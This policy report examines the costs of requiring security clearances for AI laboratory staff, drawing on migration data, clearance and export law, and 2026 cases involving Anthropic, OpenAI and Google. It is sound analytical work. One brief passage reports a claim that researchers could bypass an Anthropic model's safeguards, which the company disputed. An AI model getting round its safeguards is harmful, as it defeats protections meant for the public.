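The increase after 2018 was the largest in absolute numbers, but in percentage terms departures had been growing at least as fast before the China Initiative. Throughout the period, China spent heavily on science and offered returning researchers good posts. A broader count from ICAS, a Washington research institute, gives more support to the view that the initiative drove people out. ICAS reports that departures to all countries rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021 and accelerated by 75 per cent after 2018. Neither count has a comparison group, such as Indian scientists in the same fields, that could separate the effect of American policy from that of Chinese recruitment.

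By either count, far fewer people left than had thought about leaving. Xie and colleagues describe the number returning to China as very small compared with the number of Chinese-American scientists. The pandemic may have delayed some moves, and a professor with a laboratory and children in school can take years to leave. Still, the number of people who say they have thought about leaving is a poor predictor of how many will.

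Surveys taken after the government cut research funding in 2025 show a similar gap. In a *Nature* poll that March, reported by AAU, an association of research universities, more than 75 per cent of about 1,600 respondents were considering leaving the United States. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 researchers with NIH funding, described by ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute, 13 per cent said that their laboratories had lost people to other countries. The share of individuals who left was probably lower, since a laboratory counted if it lost even one person.

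Younger scientists may be more likely to act on what they say. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, found that the share of young biomedical scientists who expected to stay in the United States had dropped by 21 percentage points in six months, from 93 to 72 per cent of 916 respondents according to ITIF. Respondents had to recall their earlier view, which could exaggerate the change, because people who are upset now may remember having been more confident than they were. But AIP, which tracked where new physics PhDs went, found that the share of foreign graduates leaving the country had its largest one-year rise between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 academic years. AIP attributed this partly to the funding cuts, although its survey had not asked graduates why they left.

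These numbers should be compared with a baseline, because many scientists trained in the United States have always left. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked the dissertations of science and engineering PhDs who graduated between 1980 and 2019 to their later publications. About 10 per cent had left within five years and 25 per cent within fifteen, and these rates had been stable for decades. The sample excludes people who stopped publishing, and it is too early to know how many of the newest graduates will leave.

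The United States also lost less than one might expect when these scientists left. American patent holders made about 70 per cent of all patent citations to the work the scientists published before leaving, and 50 per cent of the citations to what they published abroad. The comparison applies only to published research. If a scientist takes unpublished knowledge to a foreign laboratory, as Qian Xuesen did when he returned to China, his former colleagues cannot follow his work by reading his papers.

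### Newcomers and people already there

Both the quota study and recent evidence suggest that restrictions affect who comes more than who leaves. The quotas kept out more than a thousand scientists but drove away few of those already in the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar pattern among leading Chinese-born AI researchers. Those already in the United States had mostly stayed, but more of their peers appeared to be choosing to remain in China. Its data on newcomers were limited, and China's laboratories had also become more attractive.

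An employer would notice a senior researcher's resignation but could easily miss a student who went to Toronto or Beijing instead of applying. Low staff turnover after a new security rule would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had done no harm.

In these studies, restrictions also affected people they did not formally cover. Students exempt from the quotas stayed away, American-born inventors patented less, and life scientists whom the NIH never investigated lost citations. Findings about ethnicity are less consistent in the research after 2018. Jia and colleagues found little overall difference between Asian and other scientists who had worked with China, although Asian scientists lost more citations to NIH-funded papers. In Li and colleagues' data, people of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the scientists with Chinese collaborators but 64 per cent of those in that group who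 stopped publishing. Both studies inferred ethnicity from names, which makes the comparison less precise.

### Applying these results to clearance

These restrictions worked differently from a clearance system. The quotas excluded people by birthplace without judging them individually. Federal investigators mostly examined scientists who were already doing open research, often over forms the scientists had filled in years before. A clearance applicant knows about the check in advance and normally gets a decision before starting the work. A prompt decision might cause less fear than the threat of an investigation at any time. But clearance applicants must also report foreign ties and can be punished for false answers, so the fear of making a mistake would probably remain.

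If a clearance requirement shut out nearly everyone of certain nationalities, the quotas would be the closer parallel, and most of the loss would come from people who never arrived and from colleagues who never met them. The investigations would be a better guide if officials judged each person separately. The percentages would not apply in either case. The 10 per cent fall in citations partly reflects the loss of partners and equipment in China, which a closed laboratory would not have been using. Secret work also produces few papers or public patents, so researchers could not measure its losses in the same way.

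The largest gap in these studies is that none measured whether the restrictions made any secrets safer. Congress did not design the quotas to protect secrets. The investigations after 2018 may have deterred some people from stealing research, but databases of papers and convictions cannot show thefts that never happened. Many people would accept a 10 per cent fall in citations if the investigations prevented a loss as serious as the one Klaus Fuchs caused, but that fall was far too large if they prevented only undisclosed consulting jobs.

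## What today's clearance rules would require of an AI laboratory

American law does not require a clearance to build an AI model. People need a clearance to see classified information, but most of what an AI company knows is only a trade secret. Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret by statute, no matter who discovers it, but it has created no such category for AI. A clearance requirement for AI laboratories would have to come from a new law, or from a government contract that gave their staff access to classified material.

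An AI researcher who checks whether a model gives away nuclear weapon designs already needs a clearance if the test uses Restricted Data, the legal category for atomic secrets. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code still calls for a report on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty", the words Congress chose in 1946. The law assigns most of these investigations to the Office of Personnel Management, which replaced the Civil Service Commission and must refer doubts about loyalty to the FBI. However, the Defense Department now conducts most federal background investigations. The law also requires the depth of an investigation to reflect the kind of work and the importance of the data.

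### Who can hold a clearance

The rule that only American citizens can hold a clearance comes from Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. The statute does not mention citizenship. Under the order, permanent residents and foreign students are ineligible, however long they have lived in the United States.

As a narrow exception, the order lets an agency with a compelling reason give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project. The agency can't show him anything more secret than the government would release to his own country, and investigators must be able to check his previous ten years. Under the rules for defence contractors, limited access also excludes Top Secret information and Restricted Data. A laboratory might obtain limited access for a British specialist, but it would have almost no chance of obtaining it for a Chinese one,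 because the government releases almost no secrets to China.

A naturalised citizen can apply on the same terms as someone born in the United States, but investigators will examine her foreign ties. Officials judge each file against thirteen adjudicative guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence put into force in 2017. Under the guideline on foreign influence, they ask whether relatives, friends, colleagues or property abroad could give another government a way to pressure or tempt the applicant. They consider which country is involved, how close the relationship is, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. An engineer who calls her parents in Shanghai every week has more to explain than one whose parents live in Toronto.

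Relatives abroad can count against an applicant whatever her politics, whereas the AEC's criteria, on paper, required subversive sympathies as well.

The guideline on foreign preference deals with conduct, such as taking a post in a foreign government or concealing a foreign passport. Holding a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify anyone.

### How often officials refuse

In March 2026 the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals said that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Over the previous year his office had reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons against applicants and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

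The government does not publish a reliable overall denial rate. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, written for a recruitment site, collects the official counts. In fiscal 2021 the Defense Department's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.2 per cent, but many of those cases were not clearance applications. In 2015, the last year for which the government named individual agencies, the CIA denied 8.5 per cent of cases and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported 0.0 per cent. Part of the variation comes from how agencies count, since the FBI and the State Department may drop an unsuitable applicant early and never record a denial.

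These rates are a poor guide to how an AI laboratory's staff would fare, because people with close family in China have good reason not to seek defence work. Officials denied clearance to 486 contractor employees in 2017, citing money problems in 378 cases, foreign influence in 33 and foreign preference in 23. Foreign ties seem to matter more in contested cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022) reported that foreign influence was the third most common cause of refusal in the hearings office's cases, but was not among the top five in the Defense Department's wider count. Citizens with many foreign ties would probably fare worse than the 98 per cent figure suggests, though nobody has published a separate rate for them.

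### How long it takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency. In September 2026 DCSA gave the following average times for contractors' employees, as reported by the news and recruitment site ClearanceJobs:

| Stage | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
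|---|---:|---:|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

A Q clearance requires the same tier of investigation as Top Secret, so 243 days is also a rough guide to how long one takes, although the Department of Energy makes its own decisions.

Deciding a clearance case now takes longer than investigating it. As DCSA worked through its unfinished investigations, it sent a surge of completed files to the officials who make the decisions. In March 2026 those officials had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret ones.

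The September averages are not comparable with older figures because agencies used to report only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) put the wait for a Secret clearance at 156 days on that basis. GAO also found that 86 per cent of a sample of the government's timeliness data was inaccurate, and concluded that much of the information given to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

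The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that even the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, took 148 days in early 2026, well above the government's target of 75.

DCSA's backlog of investigations has shrunk a great deal since 2018 but is growing again. It fell from a peak of 725,000 cases in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis* (2026). For the quarter to June, the Performance Accountability Council's main report put it at 121,000, while the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) put it at more than 152,000. Both figures show an increase, but the gap between them is a reason to keep GAO's warning about the data in mind.

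Clearing one laboratory's staff would add little to DCSA's workload. The agency carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, so another 1,000 would add 0.7 per cent.

The council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers who undergo government vetting start work before the final decision, after a quick preliminary determination based on forms, fingerprints and the most useful record checks. That determination took 24 days on average for high-risk posts in the quarter to June. Both figures are uncertain because many agencies do not report the data.

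Interim access has its own risk. Of the 486 contractor employees denied clearance in 2017, 165 had already received interim access. Investigators later found that 151 of those 165 had existing problems they had not disclosed.

### After the clearance, and the company's own approval

Cleared employees remain under continuous vetting, which relies heavily on automated searches of official records. It has replaced reinvestigation every few years and covers about 984,000 contractor employees. When a search turns up something, an official has to find out what it means. Cases that needed this follow-up rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter to June 2026.

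An unresolved alert can delay someone who already has a clearance. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told the government's advisory committee in September that such alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes, ExecutiveGov reported. These delays would affect a laboratory that often moves researchers between projects more than they would affect a shipyard.

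The company also needs approval. A government customer has to sponsor it, and officials examine whether foreigners own, control or influence it. One question on the ownership form asks about any agreements with foreign persons. Contractors complained in March that answering it took months of internal work, much of it on irrelevant commercial deals. An AI company that sells to customers around the world could have a very large number of agreements to report.

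Classified work also needs accredited premises. Contractors at the same meeting said that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. A laboratory starting from nothing could therefore have researchers with clearances well before it had an accredited place for them to do classified work.

### What export law already requires

Export law can restrict what AI researchers see even when their work requires no clearance. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. The law does not count permanent residents or protected refugees as foreign persons. A permanent resident can therefore see export-controlled technology without a licence, but cannot hold a full clearance.

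Most employees never need controlled information, so the rule should affect only a few jobs in a typical company. AI makes those jobs harder to identify. An aircraft manufacturer keeps its controlled drawings in files and can log who opens them, whereas a model can generate controlled information on request. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of a test for chemical, biological, nuclear or hacking abilities, which could release controlled information to whoever runs it, even if the model itself was not controlled. It therefore recommends that laboratories log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

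Companies usually comply with the rule through a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. In its guidance, the Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan keeps controlled technology away from most people, so the company needs few licences.

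For certain transfers of weapons data, the separate regulations on arms exports allow a company to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with government agents. Nationality alone does not bar an employee under that provision. The screening is much like that under the clearance guideline on foreign influence, except that the company conducts it.

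If a foreign employee needs controlled technology, the company may have to apply for a licence. Each application covers one person, and the government reads his résumé for signs that he might divert the technology. He must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Companies can release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

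The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals access to weapons data covered by the arms regulations. A laboratory cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those regulations or the more lenient ones, so it may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests, though they could still use the model for other work.

The government can also extend these controls to an entire model at short notice, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

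### What an employer may do on its own

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids a laboratory from hiring only citizens to avoid these requirements. Most employers may not reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. People on temporary visas do not have it.

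The Act makes an exception when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A genuine clearance requirement would therefore let a laboratory reject a permanent resident. Neither the laboratory's own preference for citizens nor the deemed-export rule, which does not cover permanent residents, would allow it to do so.

| Researcher's status | Foreign person under export law? | Eligible for a full clearance? | Protected against citizenship discrimination? |
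|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, by birth or naturalisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No | No | Usually |
| Refugee or person with asylum | No | No | Yes |
| Holder of a temporary work visa | Yes | No | No |

Rejecting American citizens because they were born in China would break the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by national origin. But the Act makes an exception for jobs that legally require a clearance the person does not have. A government clearance requirement would therefore let a company exclude people it could not lawfully exclude on its own.

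State law limits how a company investigates its staff. Most leading AI laboratories have their headquarters in California, whose Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm for a background report. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get written consent from the person, who can ask for a copy of the report.

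Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. His objection is serious if the report reveals a source or warns a spy. But an applicant who sees the report can point out if it describes someone else with the same name, which the AEC's employees could not do with their FBI files.

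### What is known about the workforce

All these rules depend on citizenship and immigration status, whereas the most quoted figures on AI researchers measure birthplace or education. According to Just Security, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes Americans who took degrees abroad, as well as immigrants who have since become citizens and could now apply for a clearance.

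The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the research group MacroPolo, classifies researchers by where they earned their first degree. According to Just Security, the tracker's latest figures show that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, had studied in China as undergraduates, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. The figures do not measure the share at any American laboratory.

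Just Security also cites the tracker for the claim that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. This is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's evidence that more leading Chinese researchers are staying in China, so it is safer not to rely on the claim. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives the same percentage for a different measure, the share of elite AI researchers whose first degree came from outside the United States.

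The best figure for birthplace alone covers a much wider group. Kraus reports that about 70 per cent of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers were born abroad. Since nearly everyone born in the United States is a citizen, this figure is an upper limit on the share of non-citizens, which could be far lower.

AI companies do not publish the citizenship of their staff. Kraus notes that six of the eight researchers who wrote the paper introducing the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, were born outside the United States, and that most of OpenAI's founding research team appear to have been immigrants. These examples show how much immigrants have contributed to the field, but not how many current employees would be ineligible for a clearance.

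Citizenship also takes longer for people from some countries. The United States limits how many green cards each country's nationals can receive every year, so Indian and Chinese applicants can wait years for permanent residency, and only then does the usual five-year wait for citizenship begin. By Kraus's figures, about a third of elite AI researchers come from those two countries. A citizens-only rule would exclude many of them for most of a decade or longer, even if they wanted to become Americans and had nothing damaging in their files.

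### A worked example

In this example, a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are not citizens, including 150 permanent residents. These numbers are invented because the real ones are not public. The example also assumes that nobody has a clearance yet, that every cleared post needs Top Secret, and that non-citizens hold 40% of sensitive posts, the same as their share of all posts. When a non-citizen has to leave a post, the laboratory gives it to a citizen.

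At September's average, each clearance takes:

243 days ÷ 30.4 days per month ≈ 8 months

The laboratory could require clearance for everyone, or only for 100 posts with access to its most sensitive work, such as the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

| | Clearance for all 1,000 posts | Clearance for 100 posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-citizens who must leave their posts | 400 | 40 |
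| Permanent residents among them | 150 | 15 |
| Citizens already in those posts who must apply | 600 | 60 |
| Total waiting time, in researcher-months | 8,000 | 800 |
| Refusals, if officials refuse 2 per cent | 20 | 2 |

Every number in the first column is ten times larger because the rule covers ten times as many posts, but the consequences for the people involved differ by more than that. If only sensitive posts require clearance, the 40 non-citizens who leave them can move to one of the other 900 posts, and the laboratory can look for their replacements among 540 citizens it already employs. If every post requires clearance, the 400 non-citizens have to leave the laboratory, which must then find 400 citizens with the right skills elsewhere. If its competitors are under the same rule, they will be looking for the same people.

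The waiting time is a maximum, because it counts every month a person spends without a clearance as lost. If the 600 citizens could keep working during their investigations, as Manhattan District employees did in 1947, the laboratory would save most of their time. If everyone instead started after a 24-day preliminary determination, the total would fall to about 790 researcher-months for the whole laboratory and about 80 for the sensitive posts. Either arrangement would also let in some people whom officials later refused a clearance.

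Export law would be less restrictive for the same laboratory. Only 250 of its researchers are foreign persons, and 25 of them would hold sensitive posts. The company could apply for licences for those who needed controlled technology, although licences for Chinese nationals would be the hardest to get. The 15 permanent residents who would lose their posts under a clearance rule could keep them.

The estimate of 40 assumes that non-citizens hold sensitive posts in proportion to their share of the staff, and that there are 100 such posts. A real laboratory would have to check both assumptions. If non-citizens held 60 of the 100 posts, 60 people would have to move. If the number of posts needing access to the weights grew to 300, about 120 non-citizens would be displaced and the waiting time would triple.

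If only 100 researchers have access, the other 900 have to do their jobs without seeing the same material. A laboratory where most of the staff use unreleased models and share code would need new internal barriers, much like the compartments that Szilard and Condon complained about. The example does not estimate this burden, which would fall on citizens and non-citizens alike.

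## What happened to AI laboratory staff in 2026

In June 2026 the government made Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep its foreign employees away from its two most advanced models. The government's stated reasons did not involve anything those employees had done. Four months later, prosecutors charged an engineer at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with hiding a recorder in the company's offices. He was a Saudi citizen with a green card, and the June order would not have covered him.

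### The order to Anthropic

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. In June the company released Fable 5, which *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) described as a version of Mythos with extra guardrails. Days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq.

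Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or releasing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* instead described the order as a ban on access by "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) also referred to foreign nationals.

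The difference mattered to employees with green cards, who are foreign nationals but not foreign persons. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter used the export regulations' definition of a foreign person, which excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents. An Anthropic researcher with a green card could therefore have kept using the models without breaking the order, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Anthropic's statement did not mention permanent residents, so it does not show whether they kept their access.

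Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice. Separating its own staff would have been much easier, since American employers have to check whether the people they hire may work in the country. Foreign employees therefore lost the models because of their status, while American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not identify them as American in time.

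### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused.

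The government and Anthropic were already in dispute. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted that it was on a Pentagon blacklist. Albergotti raised the possibility that the order was political retribution. The evidence for this is mostly timing, and the models' hacking abilities gave officials a real reason for concern. But according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision before it took effect and that the law did not require them to.

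The order's legal basis was probably stronger for some of Anthropic's employees than for its customers. The deemed-export rule covers the release of technology or source code. A customer who types a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. However, an engineer who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology. A foreign employee who only typed questions into the finished model would have had much the same legal argument as a customer.

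The department could reply that a user can extract much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review found this argument unconvincing, because the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

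Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

### How staff regained access

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps.

| Date | Government action | Effect on Anthropic's foreign-person employees |
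|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for both models | They could use neither model without a licence |
| 26 June | Exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and approved organisations and their foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only | They could use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Withdrew the controls on both models | They could use both models |

From 26 to 30 June, a foreign employee at Anthropic could legally use the model that the company considered too dangerous for the public, but not the public version with more safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees as a group, just as the government had earlier shut them out as a group. In both this letter and his later withdrawal of the controls, Lutnick judged the models and their protections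 rather than the people using them. The letter cited appropriate safeguards, and the withdrawal cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### What the order did to the workforce

Anthropic's foreign-person employees had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or to Fable 5 for eighteen days. Albergotti wrote that many of the company's employees were foreign nationals but gave no number. Neither he nor Anthropic said which projects stopped. An affected researcher testing Fable 5 would have had to wait or hand the work to someone else. Work on older models could have continued, because the order covered only the two newest.

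The order worried people at other companies. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a crackdown on foreign talent. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which retold that reporting, said that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff over the weekend. He told them that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depended on hiring the best people from anywhere, and that the company was still trying to work out what the order meant for everyone else.

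They had some reason to worry, because officials had already considered a broader rule. Just Security, citing The Information, says administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI signed on 2 June. If this second-hand account is accurate, Anthropic's employees experienced a temporary version of that rule ten days after the industry thought it had defeated the proposal.

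Some commentators predicted much larger effects. Albergotti thought that if the order became general policy, developing frontier models might even become illegal, because so many foreigners worked on them. Others warned that researchers would move to places with lighter rules, such as Europe. These forecasts were made within days of the letter, and the controls ended before anyone could test them. Few people could have found a job abroad and moved in eighteen days. Any lasting effect would be more likely to appear among people deciding whether to come to the United States, as it did after the immigration quotas of the 1920s.

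While the controls were in force, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which Mondaq presumes was an effort to comply. If the company can identify its foreign users, it could obey a similar order in future without turning off a model for Americans. Fewer customers would be angry, so the company would have less commercial reason to get the order lifted quickly, and its foreign employees might wait longer than they did in June.

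### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and joined OpenAI's product team as a lead engineer in July 2025. He earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million share grant when he joined, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyers told the court that he had spent 15 years in the United States, had held a green card since 2020 and was applying for citizenship, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

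Prosecutors allege that on 28 September 2026 he plugged a small recorder into the back of a television in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. He had allegedly wrapped it in toilet paper, encrypted its memory card and modified it so that it would not exchange data with the television. OpenAI found it two days later. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported that security footage showed him apparently looking behind the television. OpenAI examined the device, identified him as the likely culprit and went to the FBI. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

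Prosecutors also described evidence linking him to Saudi Arabia. He had exchanged messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative there. He agreed, but said he would not leave until his shares vested. He had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the state AI company. He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby left the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for.

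All this could fit an engineer gathering secrets for a foreign government or one who wanted inside information for his next job. Prosecutors wrote that he might have acted for his own business prospects, for a foreign government, "or both". OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

He is charged only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had done any of these things, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. This was a retreat from the government's claims in October, when FBI director Kash Patel said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence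 technology, and the director of national intelligence said the case had national security implications.

Still, at a hearing on 24 November, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, and alleged that dozens of them captured meetings at OpenAI. He also said Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material. An engineering lead might have such material for his work, so finding it does not prove theft. But if the recordings are what Parker says they are, they would strongly support the charge that prosecutors did bring.

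Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers concentrated on getting him out of jail. In October, they mainly argued that he had no reason to flee because he was about to become an American citizen, with a citizenship interview on 6 November. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his bail and not to issue him travel documents. Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody. The United States and Saudi Arabia have no extradition treaty, and an earlier suspect, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, had left the country before prosecutors could charge him.

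Tse changed his mind on 24 November and granted the defence's motion to release Alfozan, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The motion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), relied on the prosecutors' admission that they had found no new evidence of spying or trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported a bond of $1 million. Alfozan must also wear an ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in the court's district. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

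### Which checks would have covered him

The deemed-export rule did not apply to Alfozan because he was a permanent resident. An order like the one to Anthropic would not have affected him either, though it would have stopped a British colleague on a work visa.

A clearance requirement would have kept him out of any post it covered, because he was not a citizen. But it would also have excluded every other green-card holder, and he would have been eligible to apply once he became a citizen. Officials could then have considered his contacts under the guideline on foreign influence, which covers contacts such as a member of a royal family who is recruiting an engineer for a government project. Automated searches of official records would not have shown them his private WhatsApp messages, so much would have depended on whether he declared the contact.

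OpenAI could have asked its staff about such contacts, as some companies that handle weapons data do. An honest answer would have given the company a reason to talk to him, and it could have dismissed him if it later found that he had lied. The company would have had to repeat the question, since the messages continued for more than a year after he was hired. Hiring only citizens was not an option, because the law protects most permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship.

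His job also raises a problem for any scheme that vets people only by their access to computer systems. He worked on products, and the alleged harm came from getting into a room where executives talked. If OpenAI had reserved its closest checks for people who could copy model weights, it might have checked him only lightly. Limiting who could enter the conference room alone, or regularly searching it for devices, would have protected the meetings from anyone on the staff, whatever their nationality. A physical discovery and a camera led the company to him, much as decrypted cables rather than background checks exposed Klaus Fuchs.

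OpenAI's computers had also recorded some of what he was doing, and investigators could later reconstruct his questions about Saudi meetings. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that those questions alarmed anyone at the time. Such a record helps prevent harm only if somebody reads it and knows which questions are unusual for a given job. For example, an engineer who is building something for a customer might ask about that customer's meetings as part of his work.

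### Trade secrets at Google

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. His is the clearest proven case of such theft by an insider. In *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, which announced the original indictment, the Justice Department accused him of taking the information while secretly working for two technology companies based in China.

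If he began the secret second job after joining Google, a background check before hiring could not have found it. Google's best chance of catching it was to keep checking for outside employment and to watch for unusual copying of files. The same measures would catch an American secretly working for a start-up in Texas.

Prosecutors have brought at least one other case connected with Google. The indictment, published by Courthouse News (2026), accuses three relatives who lived together in San Jose of scheming to steal trade secrets. One of them, Soroor Ghandali, was an Iranian citizen on a student visa. These are allegations, so they carry less weight than Ding's conviction.

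### What three cases can show about foreign-born staff

These cases show that AI companies face a threat from insiders. They provide very little evidence about whether foreign-born employees are more dangerous than American-born ones, because so many of the people who could have been caught were born abroad.

A rough calculation shows how little. Suppose that 70 per cent of the companies' technical staff were born abroad, as among Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers, that the accusations in all three cases are correct, and that a case comes to light equally often whoever commits the offence. If a foreign-born employee is exactly as likely to steal secrets as an American-born one, the chance that the main suspect in all three cases is foreign-born is:

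0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34 per cent

The chance changes with the assumed risk:

| Risk from a foreign-born employee, compared with an American-born one | Expected share of offenders born abroad | Chance that all three are foreign-born |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half as high | 54% | 16% |
| The same | 70% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 82% | 56% |
| Five times as high | 92% | 78% |

Three foreign-born suspects would be only about 1.6 times as likely if foreign-born staff posed twice the risk of other staff than if the risk were the same. The cases should therefore make anyone who thought before 2026 that birthplace made no difference slightly less confident, but they give little support to the view that it makes a large difference.

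Even this probably overstates the evidence, because some kinds of theft are more likely to become known than others. The FBI looks hard for theft that benefits foreign governments, and a suspicious flight to Riyadh attracts more attention than one to Boston. An employee who takes files to an American competitor may face a private lawsuit or no consequences. The calculation would be more informative if companies published how many employees they had caught misusing secrets, including those they dismissed without calling the police, and how many of their staff belonged to each group.

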